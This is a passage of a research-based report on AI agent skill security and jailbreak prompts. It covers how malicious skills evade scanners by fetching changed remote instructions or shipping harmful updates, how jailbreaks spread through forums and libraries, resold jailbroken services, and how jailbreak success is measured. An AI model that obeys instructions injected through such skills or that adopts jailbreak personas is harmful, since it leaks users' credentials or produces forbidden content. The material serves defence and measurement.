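A small firm called Workloft tried SkillSpector, a free scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob (2026) report in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* that the scanner raised 276 serious alarms, although none of the items was malicious. Seven alarms pointed to real but known risks. Many of the others were triggered by documentation or security tools that quoted an attack to prevent it. Workloft had turned off the scanner's optional language model, which might have recognised some of these quotations as harmless.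 The scanner blocked nine of the ten malicious skills that the firm planted, but ten is too few to give a reliable rate.

Other tests have found the same trade-off. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combined 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Detectors trained on examples caught most malicious skills but flagged unfamiliar harmless ones, while ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills. The detector presented in *MalSkills* (2026) caught 92% of malicious skills, slightly fewer than Cisco's scanner did, and raised far fewer false alarms. Its developers ran that test on their own collection, so an independent test could be less favourable.

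Running several scanners together doesn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues combined scanners for malicious code with detectors for prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, most pairs with high recall flagged the majority of harmless skills. When both tools had to raise an alarm, the pairs generally missed most attacks. An imperfect scanner is better used to choose which skills people should read first. *SkillScreen* (2026) does this by sending high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. It checks only the instructions, so it can't detect harm that exists only in an accompanying script.

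### Attacks that arrive after the check

Even a perfect scanner can check only the content submitted to it. In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested this limit with a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then changed the page. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's submission and review through public GitHub records. AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents is harder to confirm, and the company sells security products.

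Attackers can also change the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills, then released updates containing code to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Li, Wu and colleagues say the campaign ran throughout July 2026 and affected programmers' own computers and the automated systems that build and test software. Such systems may install the same skill many times, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller than the number of downloads.

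### What ClawHub checks now

By September 2026, ClawHub's public audit page for each skill combined four checks, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*:

- NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for suspicious instructions and code.
- Tencent's A.I.G, short for AI-Infra-Guard, looks for known patterns of weakness in the instructions.
- VirusTotal reports known malware and the results of antivirus engines.
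- ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, considers these results together with the skill's files, the permissions it asks for and information from its publisher.

ClawScan mainly checks whether the parts of a skill are consistent with each other. A skill for publishing blog posts needs access to the user's blog, but a weather skill doesn't need to read a file of passwords. ClawHub reports how much power a skill has separately from what the user should do about it, so a legitimate publishing tool might get "Review" with a medium risk level. Low-confidence findings don't appear on the public page.

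This approach is well suited to detecting false prerequisites, since a tool for summarising videos shouldn't need an unknown program from a stranger. It is less suited to detecting skills like money-radar, whose links matched its stated purpose of recommending financial products. NVIDIA's scanner was added to the system after Unit 42's study, and nobody seems to have published a test of the current combination. OpenClaw says the audits don't guarantee safety.

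If a skill turns out to be harmful, OpenClaw can hide or remove it, block new installations, cancel its publisher's access and ban repeat offenders.

### A checklist for users

The first two steps apply to any borrowed prompt. The others matter mainly for agents and for applications that load prompts automatically.

| Step | What to do | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | Read the whole text and any scripts, in an editor that shows invisible characters | About six or seven minutes for the text of an average skill | A harmful step can look reasonable |
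| Remove what you don't understand | Delete the passage and test the prompt again, or choose another | The prompt may stop working properly | Harmful lines may be perfectly clear |
| Limit permissions | Give the agent only the folder, accounts and internet access that the task needs | More interruptions and less automation | The agent can still give bad advice |
| Fix the version | Keep the version you checked and refuse automatic updates | Delayed improvements and security fixes | Pages that the skill links to can still change |

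Readers should look especially for requests to install something, paste a command, enter a password or fetch more instructions from the web. If a skill won't work without an unfamiliar program, it is safest not to use it. The longest skills, which can run to nearly 30,000 words, are impractical to read, and many users can't judge a script at all. Users can instead choose a shorter skill or a text-only one. A shorter skill may not give worse results, since compact skills did better than the longest ones in SkillsBench.

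A skill's permissions depend partly on the agent program that runs it. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill runs in isolation through Anthropic's service for developers but can have all of the user's access to the computer in Claude Code. Claude Code now has optional settings that restrict which files and internet addresses it can reach. A user could also try a new skill first on a spare computer or account that contains nothing private.

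*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft carries out the last step, fixing versions. A program calculates a hash for each skill, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. A daily check takes about six seconds and reports every change. The firm then waits 14 days before trusting the new version, unless someone gives a written reason to hurry. The check gave the right result in all ten of the firm's tests, including one in which the firm had added a single line to a skill's instructions. But the check detects only changes to the saved files. It would miss files that were already malicious when the user first saved them, and it would not have detected the change to AIR's web page.

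### A checklist for registries

| Step | What to do | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Verify publishers and restrict new accounts | Fewer contributors, and less privacy for them | Attackers can take over a trusted account |
| Scanning | Scan every version and have people review the alarms | Many hours spent on false alarms | Misses new methods and later changes to linked pages |
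| Delay | Hold new skills and updates for several days | Slower security fixes | Patient attackers can wait |
| Recall | Block the skill and warn everyone who installed it | Records of who installed what | Can't recover stolen data |

Requiring a week-old GitHub account was a very weak identity check, since an attacker could register accounts and wait. Upload limits on new accounts would have been more effective, because the two busiest accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages that Antiy counted, or 90%. With a limit of five skills a day, like the one prompts.chat can place on suspicious accounts, the busiest account could have published five on 31 January instead of 354. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but identity checks would have made that slower and more expensive.

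A registry also has to decide whether to publish or block a skill while it waits for review. Publishing it with a warning, as ClawHub does with "suspicious" skills, spares honest authors a delay but leaves users exposed. Blocking it protects users, but will drive some authors away if false alarms are common. Considering the skill's permissions would help, because a mistake about a skill that only formats text matters less than one about a skill that can run commands.

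A seven-day delay before users can install new skills would probably have stopped most of ClawHavoc, because Koi exposed it five days after the first malicious skill appeared. Koi found the skills because they were public, so outside researchers need to be able to read new skills during the delay. Otherwise, only the registry's own staff can find the malicious ones. Updates need the same delay, since the July attackers added their harmful code later. Urgent security fixes should have a faster route, with a person checking them.

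Removing a listing prevents new installations but leaves the skill on computers that already have it. To recall a skill, the registry has to contact those users or have the agent program check its installed skills against a list of harmful ones. Koi's Clawdex tool does this check for OpenClaw. The warning also needs to tell people what the skill could have taken. Someone who ran the fake helper program has to remove the malware and then change their passwords and keys, because deleting the skill doesn't do either.

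## How jailbreak prompts spread through shared libraries

People who share jailbreak prompts usually label them so that others can find them, whereas attackers hide prompt injections. Researchers have used these labels to count jailbreak prompts in public collections. The main count is now three years old. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

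The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats that people join by invitation), three websites and two existing datasets.

### Why 9.3% isn't a general rate

Shen and colleagues relied mostly on users' own labels, and the share of jailbreaks varied enormously from one source to another.

| Source | Prompts | Jailbreaks | Share | How the researchers identified jailbreaks |
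|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | 8,754 | 405 | 4.6% | Users' "jailbreak" tag |
| AIPRM | 3,930 | 25 | 0.6% | The word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | 166 | 2 | 1.2% | Two researchers read the prompts |
| A dataset of prompts from screenshots | 50 | 0 | 0% | Two researchers read the prompts |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, on Reddit | 654 | 24 | 3.7% | Tags on posts |
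| Four Discord servers with mixed content | 1,013 | 376 | 37% | Tags on posts |
| Five sources that supplied only jailbreaks | 573 | 573 | 100% | Tags on posts, or the purpose of the site |

The last row includes r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks, and JailbreakChat, a library of them. It also includes r/ChatGPT, a general forum with 163,549 posts in the collection. People surely shared ordinary prompts there, but the researchers took prompts only from posts with certain tags, and all 176 they collected were jailbreaks. They also looked for Discord servers with channels that collected prompts, particularly jailbreaks.

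Without the five jailbreak-only sources, the overall share falls to 5.7%. FlowGPT, AIPRM and Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, which most resemble ordinary prompt libraries, had a combined share of 3.4%. The shares for FlowGPT and AIPRM differ sevenfold, so a library operator would learn more from the figure for the most similar site in the table than from any total.

The labels are unreliable because the study counted a jailbreak as an ordinary prompt if the uploader left off the tag, perhaps to avoid attention. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925), but their agreement doesn't show that the users' tags were right.

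Tags can also overstate the number of jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled data from the same project. They started with 3,219 supposed jailbreaks, more than twice the published count, so the two sets can't be matched item by item. Removing duplicates left 2,674. They set aside 1,036 of these, all from FlowGPT, because they were mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. They confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks, which are meant to work with any request a user adds.

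### From forums to websites

Jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. In one of the most widely copied types, the user tells the model to play a character with no rules. Shen and colleagues first saw this type on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and Discord a month later.

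Prompts that started on Discord took longer to spread. One type took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another not to post it publicly in case AI companies noticed it. A library's staff may therefore not see a jailbreak until months after people began using it.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a change in users' habits. But their JailbreakChat data end in May and their AIPRM data in June, so from September the "websites" category contained only FlowGPT. They also stopped collecting Reddit posts at the end of November, so the December figure excludes Reddit. FlowGPT clearly became the busiest of the sources they studied, but the figures can't show that libraries in general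 had overtaken forums.

One advantage of FlowGPT over a forum was that visitors could use a prompt on the spot, with a model already attached. According to Shen and colleagues, people began publishing the prompt and model together as a kind of service, which they promoted on forums. About 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5, and fewer than 3% were for the more capable GPT-4.

### The people who share them

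Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active was a Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. Its owner quickly adapted prompts for GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

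If each of the 632 occasional accounts posted a single prompt, the other 171 supplied slightly more than half of the jailbreaks whose posting account is known. On one Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks. These figures count accounts, and one person may have had several.

Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. The comments under their posts were often about whether the prompt worked at all.

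A much larger study supports this, but less strongly than it appears to. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million chatbot conversations and analyzed a sample of about 104,000. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary messages by most measures of vocabulary, readability and structure. But the study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's words as toxic, so it would include an exchange of insults and might miss a polite request that got the model to produce malware.

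### Why most variants died out

To see which jailbreaks were versions of one another, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used a program to find groups of prompts with many links to each other and few to prompts outside the group, and identified 131 groups.

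These groups, which the study calls "communities", are families of similar texts. The word has caused some confusion. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) refers to "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which a reader could easily take to mean 131 forums.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families each appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

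People create new jailbreak variants largely by imitating prompts they have seen. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the "Expert" groups copied existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing the same character names and pretexts.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families lasted because their prompts worked, since people share and revise jailbreaks that succeed and soon forget the rest. This is plausible, but a good prompt in a quiet chat room could also disappear because few people saw it. Some of the small families may also have been new when data collection ended. An idea can also outlive its family, because a rewrite that falls below the similarity threshold counts as a new family. The family that Shen and colleagues first saw in January 2023 stopped spreading after October, possibly because companies such as OpenAI had kept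 updating their models to resist it.

### JailbreakChat

JailbreakChat was a library that contained only jailbreaks. The podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Empathy for AIs* identifies its creator as Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. According to Fortune (2023), Albert treated a chatbot's refusal to answer a question, such as how to pick a lock, as a puzzle to solve.

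JailbreakChat worked much like an ordinary prompt library. Anyone could submit a prompt, usually a template, and it went online after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote prompts up or down based on whether they worked, and the site ranked prompts by net votes.

These votes were probably more informative than votes on an ordinary library, because users can more easily see whether a model has refused than whether it has summarised a contract correctly. But the totals were cumulative, so a prompt could stay near the top after OpenAI had blocked it, unless earlier voters came back to change their votes. PromptBase's lists of all-time bestsellers had a similar problem.

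The two main studies of the site differ on how long it stayed active, and neither gives a closing date. Shen and colleagues collected 79 prompts and report that updates stopped after May 2023. Piet and colleagues say the site was maintained from early 2023 to 2024, and they used 188 archived copies dated between 26 February and 27 December 2023. Both accounts may be right, since the site could have stopped adding prompts in May but stayed online and kept collecting votes.

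### Why people want jailbreak prompts

Most evidence on motives for jailbreaking comes from ordinary chatbot users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information. Many gave more than one.

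The survey defined jailbreaking so broadly that it included asking again in different words. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Many respondents probably never used a shared jailbreak prompt. Crime wasn't among the reasons offered, and few people would admit to it in a survey, so the results can't show how common it is.

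Sexual role-play is another common motive. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit users who wanted intimate or explicit stories with chatbots. Some of these users got past the filters and posted screenshots. The 1,036 role-play prompts that Piet and colleagues removed suggest such role-play was a large part of what FlowGPT users meant by "jailbreak". These prompts are hard to identify automatically. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary ones that ask ChatGPT to play a character.

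Security researchers also use circulated jailbreaks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, uses the 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from the 2023 collection to study how software can tell the two apart. Nobody seems to have measured what share of a library's visitors are security researchers.

### The paid trade

Some people pay for what these libraries offer for free. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for AI services aimed at criminals. They found 25 listings for such services among 13,353 dated between November 2022 and October 2023. The 25 listings covered 14 products, all of which were advertised as able to write malicious code. Ten were also advertised as able to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money.

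A seller can build such a service by putting a jailbreak prompt in front of an ordinary commercial model and charging for access. The customer sees only a chat window. Lin and colleagues list three services of this type, and EscapeGPT was probably a fourth. Their table puts it among the services that used "uncensored" models, which have no safeguards to get around, but its network traffic contained references to GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak setting. The part of its prompt that they recovered resembled an entry on JailbreakChat, so customers paying $64.98 a month seem to have been getting something close to a free prompt.

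Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. The researchers paid for three services, including the well-known WormGPT, but never received access. Other buyers reported the same experience with WormGPT.

Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This is the best available figure for a single seller's income, but it doesn't show how many customers received a working product.

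Lin and colleagues also found 198 free projects that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. Of these, 125 were on Poe, a chatbot site run by Quora, and 73 were on FlowGPT. At least 52 of the FlowGPT projects displayed their jailbreak prompt, so anyone could copy it. The malicious projects on FlowGPT had an average usage count of 10,603, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary ones. A few very popular projects could account for much of that difference, and the counts don't show what people used the projects for. In March 2024, five months after the researchers reported the projects, 63 of the 73 were still on FlowGPT.

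More recent research suggests that these services attracted more talk than use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that developers advertised new "Dark AI" models on most of the major forums until late 2024. Users discussed them at length, but the chats they posted were mostly very general. The discussion then turned to sharing well-known jailbreaks for open models that people run on their own computers. Old jailbreaks keep working on these models because a downloaded copy doesn't change, whereas a company can update a model on its own servers to block them. However, the models people run themselves are slower, generally much weaker, and need powerful hardware.

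Paid services still exist, however. In August 2026, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, 2026) described a company that resold jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok. The company operated on the open web, appeared in Google's search results, and published prices for five subscription plans. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) described another subscription service, which the security company Sophos had found on a hacking forum. These cases show that sellers still see a market, but not how many people are buying.

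### Where sharing takes place now

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), which reported that members were moving to Discord and to decentralised sites. urlert, a website-scanning service, lists one independent forum where users share jailbreaks for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It runs on Lemmy, free software for building Reddit-style forums, and urlert rates its traffic as low. Researchers will find sharing harder to follow in these places than on Reddit, since they need an invitation to each Discord server and have to find the small forums one by one.

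FlowGPT now offers "uncensored" chat, so its visitors have less reason to look for jailbreak prompts. A new count of prompts tagged "jailbreak" would therefore be a poor measure of what visitors can get the models to write.

No count of jailbreak prompts in public libraries seems to exist for any period after December 2023. Larger and newer totals don't show how many jailbreaks people post in libraries. A 2025 *SoK* on prompt security (not the one on agent skills) combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but these are research datasets. The benchmark by Piet and colleagues has about 3,900 jailbreaks, of which 3,000 are repeated random draws from 76 JailbreakChat prompts. They drew ten for each day to imitate how users might choose among them.

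A library could estimate its own share of jailbreak prompts with fairly little work. If its staff read 1,000 random prompts and found that 3% were jailbreaks, the true share would probably be within about one percentage point of that. At 30 seconds per prompt, the reading would take a little over eight hours. The staff would first have to decide whether sexual role-play counts as a jailbreak, because that choice could change the result a great deal on a site like FlowGPT. A sample would be unnecessary for prompts.chat, since one person could read all of its roughly 2,050 prompts in about 17 hours.

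## Measuring how well circulated jailbreak prompts work

Counting the jailbreak prompts in a library doesn't show how dangerous they are, because many of them don't work. Researchers test them by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when someone adds a given jailbreak prompt:

attack success rate = forbidden requests answered ÷ forbidden requests tried

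A jailbreak prompt's measured success rate depends on which requests the researchers choose and what they count as an answer. It also means little without a baseline, which is the success rate for the same requests with no jailbreak.

Suppose a tester tries ten requests. Without a jailbreak, the model answers four of them because they are fairly harmless, such as a request for political campaign emails, and refuses the other six. With the jailbreak, it also answers four of those six, but only one of the new answers is useful. The other three are vague or wrong.

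| Requests tested | What counts as an answer | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Anything but a refusal | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| All ten | A useful answer | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| The six that the model refused | Anything but a refusal | 0% | 67% | 67 points |
| The six that the model refused | A useful answer | 0% | 17% | 17 points |

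The tester could truthfully report any rate in the fourth column. The 80% figure is the most impressive, but half of the successes it counts came from requests that didn't need a jailbreak.

### Poor questions and repeated attempts

Some published tests include many requests that hardly need a jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful questions, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the original study, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak.

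The number of attempts matters too, because many studies count a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. A study that allows a jailbreak many attempts but tries the plain request only once will therefore make the jailbreak look more effective than it is.

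The best jailbreak in the original study had a success rate of 88% on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, with about 50 attempts per question. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 the questions without a jailbreak, 50 times each, on a setting that makes its answers unusually varied, and reached 83%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but the jailbreak clearly added much less than its 88% suggests.

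### What Shen and colleagues found in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts they had collected from forums and libraries, taking five from each of the 11 largest families. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's rules then prohibited, ranging from malware to legal advice. Asking every question five times with each prompt produced 107,250 samples. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms.

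| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Difference | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | +0.275 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | +0.243 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | +0.179 | 0.950 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | +0.084 | 0.973 |
| PaLM2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | +0.027 | 0.910 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | +0.013 | 0.939 |

The average jailbreak had a 68.5% success rate on GPT-3.5, but the model answered 41% of the questions without one. Dolly, an early open model, answered nearly all of them without a jailbreak, so a high success rate on Dolly is almost no evidence that the jailbreaks work.

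The averages also combine two different groups of questions. In six scenarios, including fraud, malware and hate speech, GPT-3.5 answered about 9% of questions asked without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak raised that to 60%. In the other seven, which included legal, financial and health advice, the rate rose only from 69% to 76%. The jailbreaks were therefore much more effective on questions the model usually refused than the overall difference of 27.5 points suggests.

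Some jailbreaks made the models refuse more often. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of questions about political lobbying when asked directly, but only 89.6% with the average jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found from the replies that some prompts were badly designed for these questions. One gave the model such a narrow role that it refused to write campaign emails as outside its purpose. On PaLM2, jailbreaks lowered the success rate in five of the 13 scenarios, so its average hardly changed.

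The best prompts were far more effective than the average. Of the 55 prompts, 15 had success rates above 0.95 on GPT-3.5. Five exceeded 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, which averaged 0.644 on GPT-3.5. This was only 0.04 below the average for prompts from the large families, so popularity was a poor guide to whether a prompt worked. It was a somewhat better guide to which prompts worked best, since 27% of those from large families scored above 0.95, compared with 12% of those from smaller families.

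### The November 2023 update

The same 55 prompts did almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. On the 6 November version, their average success rate fell to 0.103 and the best prompt's to 0.477. Of the 55 prompts, 39 (71%) had a success rate below 0.1.

The baseline hardly changed, at 0.416, so someone who pasted in an average circulated jailbreak was about a quarter as likely to get an answer as someone who simply asked. With some of these prompts, the new version refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts regardless of the question.

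However, the protection was fragile. Slightly altering the best prompt raised its success rate from 0.477 to as much as 0.857. Three of the 129 prompts from the smaller families still had success rates above 0.8 without any changes. An update like this can stop most people who copy an old prompt word for word, but it is less effective against people willing to experiment.

### Replies that don't help anyone

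Many studies have used a looser rule than Shen and colleagues did, counting a jailbreak as successful whenever the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this rule greatly exaggerates how well jailbreaks work. When they tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% on GPT-4, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

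Souly and colleagues' alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden questions and an automated grader. The questions are specific, have answers that a grader can check, and cover subjects that all the main AI companies prohibit. The researchers wanted to avoid questions such as "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?", which is in the set by Shen and colleagues and lists no symptoms. The grader gives refusals a score of 0. It rates other replies for how specific and convincing they are, scales both ratings from 0 to 1, and averages them.

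To check their grader, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. They then tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective jailbreaks used a second AI model to write a new attack for each request, so they couldn't be copied from a library as fixed text.

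A persistent attacker would do better than those averages. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each question gave scores between 0.95 and 0.99. But someone has to read the replies to find the best one, and a person who doesn't know the subject may choose a convincing wrong answer.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that the grading rule had an even larger effect. They tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind succeeded 96.0% of the time when they graded replies by searching for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI grader followed StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, the model had only restated the request in other words.

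They also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, the AI grader gave 50%, and one author's informal reading gave about 42%. Some replies that passed the looser test were incoherent. But a single attempt at each request had produced no successes under any of the rules, so repetition alone got some harmful answers from the model.

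### The jailbreak tax

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. It takes an expert to judge whether a set of harmful instructions would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these subjects, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

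jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers that a jailbreak obtains. Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 90% of questions (its attack success rate), and its tax of 50% halves the accuracy of a model that is normally right 80% of the time. The user then gets correct answers to 36% of the questions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5).

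The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost when it is jailbroken, varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally answered 93.9% of the school mathematics questions correctly. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while some others barely affected it. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics questions to mention subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would block them. Jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax.

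*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in newer models. Across 28 jailbreaks applied to science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Weaker models often couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks at all.

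Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement between Llama models of different sizes, but they tested older models with different attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which makes the loss look smaller. In a preliminary test on a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals still lost an average of 40%. The tax may therefore remain large for complicated work, but it offers little protection when someone wants a factual answer from a leading model.

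### Known jailbreaks on newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, contains the closest thing to a recent test of circulated prompts. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and had AI graders check the replies against its policies. Depending on the subject, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering gave unsafe replies to between 0.1% and 0.5% of requests, and the faster version to between 2.2% and 6.6%. OpenAI says its recent models handle plain forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the rate without a jailbreak is probably close to zero.

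These rates are far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, although the questions, jailbreaks and graders differed. The system card doesn't name the jailbreaks, and a few prompts can work well even when the average over many is low.

SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* described several groups of researchers who had reportedly jailbroken GPT-5. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI tested jailbreaks it already knew about, while researchers can design new ones for a particular model.

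OpenAI has since made its tests harder. In the test reported in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), attackers could change their approach during a conversation. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, though OpenAI was still revising the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks that AI attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so the model wasn't simply recognising its training examples. OpenAI ran the test without the extra filters on its public products, which a copied prompt would also have to get past.

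Nobody seems to have published a test of jailbreak prompts from public libraries on a leading 2026 model, so the evidence above doesn't show exactly how well they work today. They probably work poorly, because AI companies can read the same libraries and train their models and filters on what they find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

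Circulated prompts also change slowly enough for filters to keep up. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own classifications reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary requests. The test was fairly easy because its jailbreaks were repetitive, but people who copy prompts from a library also tend to reuse the same ones.

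### Attacks that experts build

Expert testers who study a particular model and keep adjusting their attack until it works have much more success than people who copy old prompts. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a single toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, which can reliably produce accurate, harmful information over many exchanges.

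The UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding one for biological misuse took them 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Protection still differed between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

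Zhu and colleagues found that success varied widely between jailbreaks. They tested their collection against the filter that protects three Claude models from requests about biological weapons. The strongest jailbreak, found by an automated search against that filter, got past it for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. A few others got through more than half the time, but the rest almost always failed, even though experienced testers had made most of the collection.

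Once someone publishes an expert's attack, anyone can copy it, and it may work for them until the model's developer blocks it. The age of a prompt therefore matters as well as its source. The operators of a prompt library have more reason to worry about a jailbreak posted yesterday than about one from 2023.

### Models that people can download

Old jailbreaks remain more useful on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested was a fixed template published in 2023, much like those in public prompt libraries. They used it on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. With one attempt per request, an AI grader marked 50% of the answers as successful, compared with none when the requests were sent without the template. The 50% is uncertain because another grader, a classifier trained on people's preferences, marked none as successful.

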